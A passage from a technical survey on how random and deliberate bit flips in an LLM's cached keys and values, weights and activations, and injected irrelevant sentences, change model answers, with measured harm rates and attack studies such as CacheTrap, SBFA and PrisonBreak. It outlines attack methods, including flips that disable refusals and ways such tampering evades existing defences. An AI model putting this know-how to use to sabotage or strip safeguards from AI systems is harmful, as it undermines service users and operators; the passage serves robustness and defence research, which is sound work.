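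There are other reasons not to rely heavily on repair. Removing a component, or replacing its output with one from another prompt, produces values of ordinary size, so these experiments don't test whether the later layers could absorb a value of 10^37. A good average per token also doesn't guarantee a stable answer, because even rare token changes add up over a long text. The results that showed the mildest effects were measured by perplexity, which can miss the loss of rare facts, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu found with rounded activations.

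The fault-injection results are still consistent with some recovery before the output, since Huang and colleagues found that activation faults did more harm in the last layers. This pattern would follow more clearly from repair than from redundancy. But an error in the last layers also has less chance to turn into a harmless direction, which may be enough to explain the pattern.

### From a changed word to a changed cache

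An error reaches later positions either through a changed token or through the cache. *Chaos in reason* (2026) separated these two routes by disturbing a prompt by about 10^−4, far less than any change of wording would. At first, the generated text was the same as the text from the original prompt. Then a token changed, and the two texts diverged.

The researchers next limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With a medium-sized window, the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed, and the texts never diverged. They diverged again, after a delay, when the window was large enough to keep the prompt. The tokens generated while the disturbed prompt was still in the medium-sized window must also have had slightly wrong keys and values, but these errors were too weak to change the text. Evicting a damaged cache entry early enough might likewise have no visible effect,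 if the error is this small and the answer doesn't need the entry.

A changed word and a corrupted cache thus both affect later tokens through the cached keys and values. The model could have produced the keys and values of "rest" from a correct sentence, but a bit flip may leave a vector that no text would produce.

Experiments suggest that random noise harms coherence more than substituted text does. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied phrases that make a model change language, and compared two ways to remove the trigger's effect from a prompt. Random noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases, while replacing the trigger with neutral words kept the output coherent. In Canarypwn's cache test, noise also did far more damage than entries from an unrelated text.

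Corrupted cache entries aren't always abnormal, however. A flip in a low mantissa bit leaves a cached number well within its normal range, and a server that gives a request another request's cache block supplies keys and values that are normal but belong to the wrong text. Normal values don't guarantee a correct answer, either. The misleading passages that led Gemini to wrong answers were fluent, and the model computed every key and value from them correctly.

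Errors in activations and errors in the prompt also need different fixes. Even if later layers repair a disturbed activation, the wrong keys and values it caused stay in the cache. The server can remove them completely by discarding the cache and recomputing it from the text, as long as the text is correct. After a typo, recomputing would produce the same cache, because the mistake is in the text.

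## What does one damaged cache block do to the requests that share it?

A server normally doesn't recompute a block it has already stored, so a damaged one stays in use. In Qwen3-8B, one flipped bit in the cached copy of a shared system prompt usually leaves all the answers coherent, though it changes many of them. On programming and reasoning questions, most of the changed answers are still correct. The number of wrong answers depends on what people ask and on how many requests use the block before the server evicts it.

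### Which flips go unnoticed?

In their first paper, Yamamoto and Matsuura ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM with a system prompt of about 103 tokens, the first 96 of which filled six shared blocks. In each trial they sent between 2 and 32 requests at once, flipped one bit of a randomly chosen cached value in those blocks, and sent the same requests again. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions, or 2,400 in total. The table shows results for nine of the positions.

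| Flipped bit | Answers that changed | Trials that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| 3 | 39.0% | 0 of 150 |
| 6 (top mantissa bit) | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| 7 (lowest exponent bit) | 45.0% | 0 of 150 |
| 11 | 49.9% | 1 of 150 |
| 12 | 56.9% | 24 of 150 |
| 13 | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| 14 (top exponent bit) | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |
| 15 (sign) | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |

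The changes were almost always silent at 13 of the 16 positions (bits 0 to 11 and the sign), with one collapse in 1,950 trials. Bit 14 caused 127 of the 176 collapses, or 72 per cent.

Apart from the collapses, the size of the error has surprisingly little effect on how many answers change. Flipping bit 0 alters a value by less than 1 per cent and changes a fifth of the answers. Flipping the sign causes an error more than 250 times as large but changes only about twice as many answers. Similarly, in Huang and Wu's re-encoding tests, a small disturbance changed most of the answers that a larger one would.

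The collapses at bits 12, 13 and 14 probably all happen because the flip makes a cached value enormous, whereas shrinking a value almost to zero does little harm. Flipping bit 14 makes a value enormous if it is below 2 and tiny if it is 2 or more. Bits 12 and 13 are already set in nearly all values below 2, so flipping one shrinks the value almost to zero. They are not set in values slightly above 2, so flipping one multiplies the value by 2^32 or 2^64. Flipping bit 14 led to collapse in 85 per cent of trials, and flipping bit 12 or bit 13 did so in 16 per cent each. These figures would fit if about 16 per cent of the cached values had a magnitude of 2 or more. Measuring the cached values would show whether this explanation is right.

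### Who is affected, and for how long?

Yamamoto and Matsuura tested how far the damage spreads by sending two groups of requests with different system prompts and flipping a bit in the first group's blocks. Over 120 trials, the share of changed answers in the first group ranged from 28 per cent for bit 0 to 90 per cent for bit 14. No answer changed in the second group.

The share of changed answers stayed between 44 and 47 per cent and did not vary significantly with the number of simultaneous requests. The same fault therefore changes more answers on a busier server, in proportion to its traffic.

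They then tested whether the effect fades. After each flip, they sent 100 more requests one after another. The 240 runs covered four bits and two models, and the table gives the share of the 24,000 answers that changed.

| Flipped bit | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 34% |
| 6 | 52% | 47% |
| 14 | 91% | 100% |
| 15 | 50% | 49% |

The share did not fall significantly over the 100 requests. It trended slightly downward in all seven conditions where a trend was possible, but each model seems to have received the same requests in every run, so the later ones may have been less sensitive to the damage. A real decline would also be hard to explain, because nothing corrects the stored number. The damaged block was still in the cache at the end of every run. However, no block served more than 100 requests after its flip, so the total of 24,000 is weak evidence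 of how long a block would survive on a busy server.

### From changed answers to wrong ones

The first paper counted changes without checking whether the new answers were correct. For the second, Yamamoto and Matsuura chose tasks they could grade. MBPP+ has Python problems with automatic tests, TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions with short answers, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. They also wrote 100 borderline medical requests that the system prompt told the model to decline.

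They flipped either bit 6 or the sign bit in 30 randomly chosen cached values and tested each damaged value on every question the model had answered correctly. Each pairing of a flip with a question counts as one draw, and the main results cover 188,340 draws. The table gives the results for bit 6. The TriviaQA row covers a large set of new questions, which they used to check tentative findings from a small first set.

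| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% (0 to 6.2%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% (4.6 to 7.6%) |
| TriviaQA | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% (40 to 76%) |

The sign bit gave nearly the same shares, at 1.9, 6.2 and 60 per cent.

A task can have a high share of harmful changes and still lose few correct answers. A changed trivia answer is ten times as likely to be a harmful change as a changed MMLU-Pro answer, but a correct MMLU-Pro answer is 12 times as likely to become wrong as a correct trivia answer. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so a flip rarely changes them, but when it does, it often changes the fact itself. The long reasoning in an MMLU-Pro answer nearly always changes somewhere, but it usually still leads to the same answer letter. Changes to a program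 can also be harmless, since it can use different variable names and still pass its tests.

Some of the harm depends on how the answers were marked. The TriviaQA marking rejected answers such as "Tamar River" when the list of accepted answers had only "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves, the harmful share fell from 59 to 47 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, the model never closed the tag around its final answer in 303 of the 659 harmful draws, perhaps because it reached the length limit, so these counted as wrong. A simple format check would catch them, and without them the harmful share of changes would be about 3.2 per cent.

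The meaning of the damaged text seems to matter little. Each of the 30 damaged values made at least one correct answer wrong on both MMLU-Pro and the large TriviaQA set, including the ten in the last third of the system prompt, where the text mostly thanks customers for getting in touch.

After 11 of the 30 flips at bit 6 on the medical requests, the model still declined as instructed but then made a medical claim. In one case it attributed a stiff neck to the pillow or sleeping position. All 11 cases came from two requests, too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a flip can weaken an instruction without producing a visibly faulty answer.

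All the harm figures come from Qwen3-8B with one system prompt and cover only errors in cached values. The DeepSeek model had similar change rates in the first paper, but Yamamoto and Matsuura did not measure harm in that model.

### Why do changes and harm fall on different questions?

Yamamoto and Matsuura also had the undamaged model answer each question 16 times with random sampling. They called a question fragile if at least one of the 16 answers was wrong. The table gives the results for bit 6.

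| Task | Share of draws on fragile questions | Harm rate, fragile | Harm rate, others | Harmful draws on fragile questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50% | 7.3% | 0.37% | 627 of 659 |
| TriviaQA | 11% | 2.8% | 0 | 204 of 204 |

A flip that changes a token has much the same effect as drawing another sample, since the model continues with text it might have produced anyway. Suppose the model answers one question correctly in all 16 samples and another in only 12. If the responses to both contain a close choice between two tokens, a flip can change the text of either. The first question's other continuations also reach the correct answer, but about a quarter of the second's reach a wrong one. A flip is therefore more likely to change the text when the margin between two tokens is small, and that change is more likely to make the answer wrong when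 some of the samples are wrong.

The results fit this account well. On MBPP+, flips changed 12 per cent of the answers to non-fragile questions but made none of them wrong. On fragile questions, 22 per cent of the changes made the answer wrong. On TriviaQA that figure was 93 per cent, probably because changing the words of a short answer usually changes its meaning.

Yamamoto and Matsuura predicted the higher harm rate on fragile questions before they ran the MMLU-Pro and large TriviaQA tests, so the result is more convincing on those tests. The MBPP+ result is less certain because all 20 harmful draws fell on four problems. Sixteen samples can also miss rare mistakes. If the model answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time, it has a 44 per cent chance of answering correctly in all 16 samples, so some of the questions not counted as fragile probably were fragile.

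### New requests and continuing conversations

The figures so far are for new requests, whose own cached text also picks up errors from the damaged block. In a continuing conversation, most of the conversation's own text was cached before the flip, so it doesn't contain those errors.

On TriviaQA this halved the harm, from 0.31 to 0.16 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, the harm rate was 3.3 per cent in continuing conversations and about 3.7 per cent for new requests, a difference that could be due to chance. Answer length may explain why the two benchmarks differ. A trivia answer has only a few tokens that can use the damaged block directly, so errors in the question's cache make a large difference. A long MMLU-Pro answer has hundreds of such tokens, so errors in the question's cache add little.

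### How much would have changed without a fault?

Running the requests in a different batch, with no fault present, changed 11 per cent of the MBPP+ answers, compared with 13 per cent for a flip. It changed 17 per cent of the medical answers, the same as a flip. None of these answers became wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a different batch made 1.5 per cent of the correct answers wrong, compared with 3.8 per cent for a flip.

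The 1.5 per cent is a rough estimate, because it represents only nine questions out of 605, with a single comparison for each. Yamamoto and Matsuura had selected those 605 questions because the model answered them correctly, but when they sent them as new requests with an intact cache, the model answered only 572 correctly. Ordinary differences in how the server computed the answers therefore made 5.5 per cent of them wrong, a larger share than the 3.8 per cent of the remaining correct answers that a flip then made wrong.

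A silent flip seems to do about as much damage to long reasoning as ordinary variation in the server's calculations, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The 33 lost questions were probably among the most fragile, and leaving them out lowers the flip's harm rate. The flip's effect is clearer on TriviaQA, where all 2,160 selected questions were still answered correctly in both fault-free comparisons. Ordinary variation therefore cannot easily account for the 0.31 per cent that a flip made wrong.

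Both kinds of disturbance can also turn a wrong answer into a correct one. The harm rate leaves these cases out, so a service's overall accuracy may fall by less than the harm rate suggests.

### How many requests use one block?

The total damage depends on how long a block remains in use. Blocks in Alibaba's business traffic rarely lasted more than 97 seconds, though the longest-lived lasted 20 hours. In the consumer traffic, Wang and colleagues found that 90 per cent of blocks were last used within about ten minutes, and the longest-lived was in use for about 13 hours.

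Most of those blocks probably held text from a single request or conversation, so they are a poor guide to system prompts. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) examined system prompts separately in a week of traffic from FreeInference, a public service that agents use heavily. System-prompt blocks made up 4.7 per cent of all distinct blocks and 18.4 per cent of all uses. Half of them were in use for less than five minutes, but the longest-lived 1 per cent lasted at least 3.6 days. Some may have lasted more than a week, which a one-week log cannot show.

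Some cache blocks are also reused far more than others. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-hour sample of Alibaba's business traffic with 173,000 requests and found that 0.2 per cent of the blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the reuse. A fault in a randomly chosen block would therefore usually affect few requests or none, while a fault in one of the most reused blocks could affect thousands.

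These lifetimes describe how long the same text keeps being reused. A particular cached copy may not last that long, because the server can evict it between uses and compute a clean one for the next request. In four sets of traffic that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 to 18 per cent of the gaps between uses of a shared block were longer than five minutes, and 4 to 10 per cent were longer than an hour. A server short of memory would evict many blocks during such gaps. A prompt in constant use has no gaps this long, so a damaged copy could stay in the cache for as long as the prompt is in demand.

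A large service also keeps many copies of a cached block. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied a research agent in Microsoft 365. When consecutive calls went to the same deployment (a single serving endpoint), on average 89 per cent of the text was already in the cache. When the next call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region, this fell to 29 per cent. Caches there seem to be mostly local, so a damaged copy would reach only the requests that its own deployment handles. However, Chen and colleagues describe saving blocks to shared storage as increasingly common. If a server saved a block after the fault, other machines might load the damaged copy.

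### Estimating the damage

Yamamoto and Matsuura estimate the number of harmed answers as the harm rate times the number of requests that use the block. The harm rate applies only to answers that would otherwise have been correct, so a more exact estimate is

expected wrong answers = p × h × N

where p is the share of requests that the model would answer correctly without the fault, h is the harm rate and N is the number of requests.

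For a rough calculation, Wang and colleagues suppose that one GPU handles five requests per second. The calculation also assumes that all requests use the same system prompt and that bit 6 flips as soon as the block enters the cache. In the tests, Qwen3-8B initially answered about 60 per cent of MBPP+ problems, 43 per cent of TriviaQA questions and 61 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The last three columns give the expected number of extra wrong answers.

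| Time the block stays in use | Requests | MBPP+ | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 seconds | 485 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 291 seconds (median system prompt in FreeInference) | 1,455 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 33 |
| 20 hours | 360,000 | 630 | 480 | 8,300 |

The first two rows are probably too high, because a prompt that disappears after a few minutes is unlikely to receive five requests per second. A flip at a random time in the block's life would do half as much damage on average. Counting all changed answers instead of only wrong ones would greatly exaggerate the problem. On MBPP+, about 28,000 correct answers would change over the 20 hours, but only 630 of them would become wrong.

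The harm rate also depends on the share of questions that are fragile. If 10 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions had been fragile instead of half, the harm rate would have been about 1.1 per cent instead of 3.8. An operator can estimate the fragile share without injecting faults by sampling several answers to typical requests, provided there is a way to mark the answers.

The calculation also assumes that someone can choose which bit flips. Yamamoto and Matsuura make this assumption to study the effect before anyone has shown a physical attack on a long-lived shared block. A random fault could hit any of the 16 bits, and in the first paper 7.3 per cent of all flips caused a collapse. If an operator noticed the nonsense and cleared the cache after 100 bad answers, collapses would ruin an average of about seven answers per random flip. If the other silent bits do as much harm as bit 6, silent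 flips would do more damage in total than collapses once a block had served about 4,500 programming requests or 340 reasoning requests. The block for a popular system prompt could serve that many.

### How a fault in a weight differs

A damaged weight reaches every request on a server, while a damaged cache block from a system prompt reaches only the requests that use that prompt. If ten applications with different system prompts split the traffic equally, the damaged block reaches a tenth of the requests. If the server runs only one application, the block reaches every request, as a damaged weight does.

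An operator can check the weights with any test prompt, but a test prompt detects a damaged cache block only if it begins with the right system prompt and the request reaches the damaged copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that faults in weights are also easier to notice because they affect every request uniformly. This is probably too strong, since the effect of a wrong weight varies with the input, and Sun and colleagues found that most wrong answers caused by such faults were still coherent.

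A random fault is also much more likely to hit a weight than a shared block. The six shared blocks in these experiments take up about 14 MB, while Qwen3-8B's weights take up about 16 GB, over a thousand times as much. The difference is far smaller for agents that start with long instructions and many tool descriptions. Chen and colleagues estimate that the starting text in AppWorld, a benchmark for such agents, would alone need about 13 GB of cache in Qwen3-8B. If most of that text were shared, a random fault would be almost as likely to hit its cache as the weights.

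## How small can a deliberately chosen error be at each point?

Every fault in the previous section hit a randomly chosen cached value. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip may need only one. One flip in a well-chosen weight can leave a model unable to answer any test question, and one in a well-chosen cached value can make a model give the same answer to almost every question. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the prompt can more than double a model's error rate on maths problems. This does much less damage but requires no access to the computer's memory. When Huang and colleagues injected random faults, cache flips reduced accuracy less than weight flips did, so the average effect of random faults is a poor guide to the damage a chosen fault can do.

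### One bit in the weights

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes a search for single bit flips that ruin a model, tested on seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in BF16. Before any flip, the models correctly answered 53 to 77 per cent of MMLU questions and 83 to 96 per cent of SST-2 sentiment questions. For every model, the search found a single flip that reduced the score to zero on each test.

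The experiment allowed only flips that kept each weight within the normal range of its layer, so none of this damage came from extreme values. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, a flip could change 0.5 to −0.5 but not to 1.7 × 10^38. Random faults do most of their harm through such extreme values, but a deliberately chosen fault can do more harm without leaving the normal range.

Guessing gets 25 per cent on MMLU, so models that scored zero had probably stopped giving a valid answer letter. Flips found on MMLU also reduced Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K maths problems from 62 to 0 per cent, but its score on the easier ARC questions fell only from 83 to 41 per cent. ARC tests usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model can still score points after it has lost the ability to write an answer.

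Storing the weights as 8-bit integers helped a little. Flipping one bit among the integers was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three tests needed three to seven flips. But an 8-bit model keeps some numbers, such as its normalisation weights, in a 16-bit format. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in those numbers, one flip was enough in all 14 tests.

The attacker in this study has a full copy of the model and can calculate how its errors depend on each weight. The scores come from 100 questions and the best of three runs, which slightly exaggerates the attack's effect but cannot explain a fall from 70 per cent to zero. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers found 38 bit flips that each pushed MMLU accuracy below chance. The model's weights contain about 1.3 × 10^11 bits, so a random flip has about a one in three billion chance of being one of those 38. There may be many more such flips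 among the bits they did not test.

Earlier attacks needed several bit flips. *AttentionBreaker* (Das and colleagues, 2025) reduced the MMLU accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B from 67.3 per cent to zero with three. According to *SilentStriker* (2025), the model's perplexity rose from 12.6 to 470,000 and its output became gibberish, which makes the attack easy to notice. SilentStriker's own attack is designed to produce wrong answers in fluent language (*TFL*, 2026). The SilentStriker paper also describes PrisonBreak, an attack that used 5 to 25 flips to disable refusals while trying to keep the model useful. Removing one behaviour while preserving the rest thus seems to take more flips than breaking the model.

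### How much does the choice of flip matter?

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of choosing which bits to flip in 8-bit weights. It tests each method's 64 highest-ranked flips one at a time on 1,140 MMLU questions. The table shows how many of the 64 cut accuracy by at least half.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
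|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| Progressive bit search (2019) | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| Invisible Hands | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Much of Llama-2-7B's apparent robustness compared with Mistral-7B comes from the threshold. Llama-2-7B scored 47.1 per cent without a flip, so falling to chance would lower its accuracy by 47 per cent, just short of half. Mistral-7B started at 64.1 per cent, so the same fall would lower its accuracy by 61 per cent. Of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips, 61 did serious damage to Llama-2-7B, raising its perplexity above 1,000.

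The researchers confirmed this by flipping the same bits in models that combine Llama-2-7B with an image encoder and answer open questions about pictures. Guessing scores close to zero on such questions, and all 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. Gemma-2-2B does seem more robust, since its perplexity also stayed low after most flips. Guo and colleagues likewise found the larger Gemma3-12B the hardest model to break by changing its integer weights.

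The image test also shows that an attacker doesn't need to see the weights of the model under attack. Wang, Larson and colleagues chose the flips on the public language model, without looking at the weights of the image models built on it. *Invisible Hands* (2025) goes further and proposes a way to choose flips without gradients or data from the victim's task. The flips it chose had little effect when tested one at a time, as the table shows, but the method was designed for several flips at once.

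Models with flipped bits often gave one output over and over, such as a line break. This doesn't always lower accuracy much. At least 14 of the flips that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, yet lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth.

### Why a few weights matter so much

The harm from a wrong weight depends on the activation it multiplies. If that activation is a thousand times larger than usual, an error of 0.5 does as much harm as an error of 500 elsewhere. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes weights that multiply the largest activation in the network. Apple's *The Super Weight* first reported that a handful of weights, and in some models only one, have a disproportionate influence on a model's behavior.

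Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* by setting such weights to zero.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on easy ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
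| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight such as 0.5 makes it almost zero, which is well inside the normal range of weights in any layer. Some of the flips that Guo and colleagues found may work this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of the flips were in the second layer, in the step where the perceptron compresses its vector, which is also where Subramanian and colleagues found most of the largest weights in their models. A search that excluded that component found 18 other flips, mostly in the first layer, so protecting it alone would not have been enough.

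Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with no effect. They conclude that not every model has super weights. But they had used known super-weight locations for the first five models and picked the largest weights in the others, so the second test shows only that large weights aren't necessarily important. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) makes the same point about size. Guo and colleagues found 52 single flips that each pushed Llama-3.1-8B below chance on MMLU, so that model does have critical weights.

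These weights matter for almost any text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried. This may be why a flip chosen on one test also ruins performance on others.

Random faults occasionally hit such a weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 runs with random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small older model with about 85 million 8-bit weights in the affected layers. Each run had about 200,000 flips, yet perplexity exceeded 100 in only 26 runs. The researchers replayed individual flips from some of those runs and found some that caused a collapse by themselves. If all 26 collapses came from single flips, about 180 critical bits among the 680 million would be enough to explain them. An attacker would need to flip only one of those bits, even though they would barely affect an average over random flips.

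### One bit in a cached value

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model choose a particular answer by flipping one bit in its cache. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and fine-tuned each on four classification tasks. The success rate is the share of test questions for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, whatever the correct answer was.

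| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy without a flip | Lowest success rate for any model and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 5 | 83.5 to 93.0% | 100% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 4 | 75.2 to 87.8% | 97.1% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 4 | 65.1 to 80.5% | 97.4% |
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 6 | 94.8 to 97.2% | 98.6% |

Of the 95 combinations of model, task and chosen answer, 85 reached a 100 per cent success rate. For each answer, the researchers reported whichever flip from a short list worked best on the test questions, and an attacker could not know in advance which flip that would be. Choosing the flip this way probably made little difference, since for one answer on ARC-Easy they found 17 separate places in Llama-3.1-8B's cache where a flip succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time.

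The attack worked best on the last token of the prompt and became less reliable on earlier ones. CacheTrap calls this the last prefix token, using "prefix" for the text processed so far, whether or not other requests share it. In a service with a shared system prompt, the last token normally belongs to the customer's question, and its cached values are in the request's own part of the cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura likewise describe CacheTrap's target as the temporary cache of a single request. The high success rates therefore may not hold for a shared prefix block.

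### How much does the attacker have to know?

Al Nahian and colleagues say that their attack requires only the model's architecture, whereas attacks on weights require the weights, gradients and data. They chose the flips on a public model using 100 unrelated questions, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. Two different sets of questions produced identical flips.

But each victim was a fine-tuned version of the public model, so its weights had probably changed little. An independently trained model with the same architecture would be a much harder test, because its large values would probably be in other places. The experiments support the claim that an attacker needs the model's public parent. This was also enough for the weight flips that carried over to image models, so the cache attack has less of an advantage here than the paper suggests.

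The attacker must also change the right number while a request is running. Al Nahian and colleagues did this physically on one type of GPU, but most of their results come from bit flips made in software.

### Choosing an answer is easier than choosing a sentence

The physical test flipped the top exponent bit of a float16 value, which would turn 0.5 into 32,768. An error that large can dominate the vector that later layers receive. The vector then points in nearly the same direction whatever the question was, so the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Flipping a different value pushes the vector in another direction and may produce another answer.

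On this account, the attacker picks, from many ways of breaking the model, one that happens to produce the desired answer, without steering the model's reasoning. Suppose each such flip made a model always give the same one of four answers, with each answer equally likely to be the one it got stuck on. The chance that none of 20 flips produced a particular answer would be 0.3 per cent. Success rates near 100 per cent on classification tasks are therefore compatible with very crude control.

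CacheTrap doesn't test free text, which would be a stricter test because a support assistant that always writes the same word is obviously broken, while a model that always answers "B" looks normal on any single question. Flipping the top exponent bit usually caused collapse in Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, but those tests used BF16, so the same flip in float16 might leave more of the text intact.

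The number of possible bit flips also limits which answers an attacker can get with one flip. Llama-3.1-8B caches 32,768 value numbers per token, each with 16 bits, so a 512-token prompt offers about 270 million possible flips. With greedy decoding, each flip leads to exactly one answer. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token texts, so one flip in a cached value cannot produce every such text, let alone every sentence an attacker might want. It could still lead to some harmful answer, since a change as small as a missing "not" may be enough.

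### One sentence in the prompt

Attackers can also choose words to add to a prompt. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, which introduced CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) looked for short, irrelevant additions that make reasoning models fail at maths. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, for example, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They found such additions using DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model, then tried them on DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They report that the additions made wrong answers from these two models more than 300 per cent more likely.

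The damage may be smaller than the relative increase suggests. If a model normally gets 2 per cent of the problems wrong, a fourfold increase raises that to 8 per cent, so it still answers 92 per cent correctly. By comparison, a deliberately chosen weight flip can leave a model with no correct answers.

The same additions work on many different problems, so the attacker doesn't need to know the question. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights either, since additions developed on another model also worked on the target. The attacker only has to get a sentence into the prompt, perhaps through a document the model reads.

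Irrelevant text does not always have this effect, and it barely affected the two strongest models in Golsefid's tests. Those tests used different models and problems from CatAttack, so we cannot tell from them how much of CatAttack's effect came from selecting the words. But selection probably matters, because chosen tokens did more damage than random ones in Chan and colleagues' small models.

### Chosen activations

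In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) freely changed the activations of a few tokens to try to dictate what the model would write next. In some cases, this dictated up to 1,000 following tokens exactly. The number of tokens he could dictate grew in proportion to the number whose activations he controlled.

Fort estimated that an attacker must control between 16 and 25 bits of activations for every bit of output. A vector of 2,048 numbers in a 16-bit format has 32,768 bits. If each bit of output requires 20 bits of activations, an attacker who controls the whole vector could determine about 1,640 bits of text, or roughly 105 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The ratio was similar in models whose sizes differed by a factor of a hundred, and when he changed the input tokens instead of the activations.

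This result concerns how much text an attacker can dictate by changing whole vectors. CacheTrap is a better guide to the smallest harmful change, because it flips only one bit in the cache. Flipping the same bit just after the model computes the value, before it is stored, would put the same wrong number in the cache. One bit should therefore be enough in an activation too, although this is an inference and the flip would be much harder to time.

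### The four points compared

| Place | Smallest chosen change | Effect | Knowledge used | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One irrelevant sentence | Chance of a wrong maths answer more than doubled | Ability to test additions on another model | Adding text to the prompt |
| Weights | One bit | Accuracy of seven models fell to zero on two tests | A full copy of the model, or of its public parent in some tests | Changing the weights in memory |
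| Activations | One bit, inferred from the cache result | Probably the same as in the cache | As for the cache | Changing a number during one pass |
| Activations, to dictate text | All activations of a few tokens | Exact control of up to 1,000 tokens | A full copy of the model | Changing many numbers during one pass |
| Cache | One bit of a cached value | Chosen answer given to at least 97% of questions | The public parent of the model | Changing the cache during one request |

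The sentence in the prompt makes by far the largest of these changes inside the model. If it has ten tokens, Qwen3-8B computes more than 700,000 new numbers for their keys and values. But it does the least damage because these numbers are consistent with each other, as they are with a typo. It is also the easiest attack, since anyone who can send the model a prompt can try it.

A single well-chosen bit flip is enough in both the weights and the cache, so it is hard to rank them by their worst cases. They differ more in how long the damage lasts. A corrupted weight stays until someone reloads the model, whereas the flip in CacheTrap affects one request. The damage from a chosen flip in a shared cache block would last for a time between those two. Yamamoto and Matsuura chose cached values at random, so their harm rates don't show how much harm the best-placed flip in such a block could do.

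### Does tampering with the cache leave a trace?

Al Nahian and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Existing defences scan the prompt for suspicious phrases or compare the weights with a clean copy, so neither would detect a damaged cache. The model also behaves normally again as soon as the request ends.

The wrong number stays in memory for as long as the software keeps the cache, so a server could detect it by comparing the block with a checksum made when the block was filled, or by recomputing the block from the text. Ordinary rounding can make a recomputed cache differ slightly from the original, but it would not turn 0.5 into 32,768. Even a simple limit on the size of cached values might catch a change that large. Guo and colleagues kept their weight flips within the normal range to avoid this kind of check, but CacheTrap does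 not restrict its flips this way.

An attacker who repeats the flip on many requests also leaves evidence in the answers, because the same answer will appear far too often, as it did with many of the weight flips that Wang, Larson and colleagues tested. A single wrong answer would be much harder to recognise.

Once the software discards the cache, only the text remains. An investigator could run the same prompt again and get a different answer, but this wouldn't prove there was a fault, because a different batch can also change the answer. Similarly, reloading the model from an intact file removes both a flipped weight and the evidence of it. Damage in a shared prefix block can be inspected for as long as it can affect new requests.

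## Has cached memory failed in deployed systems, and what catches it?

Software errors have damaged cached memory in deployed systems, and the models often kept giving plausible answers. Hardware faults are a less certain threat. Researchers can flip bits in the memory of some GPUs, and CacheTrap did so in the cache of a single request, but nobody has shown such a flip in a long-lived block shared by several requests. A checksum stored with each block catches nearly any later change to it, but not a block that was wrong from the start or that belongs to another text. The model's answers seldom reveal either problem.

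### Two copies of a model, one shared cache

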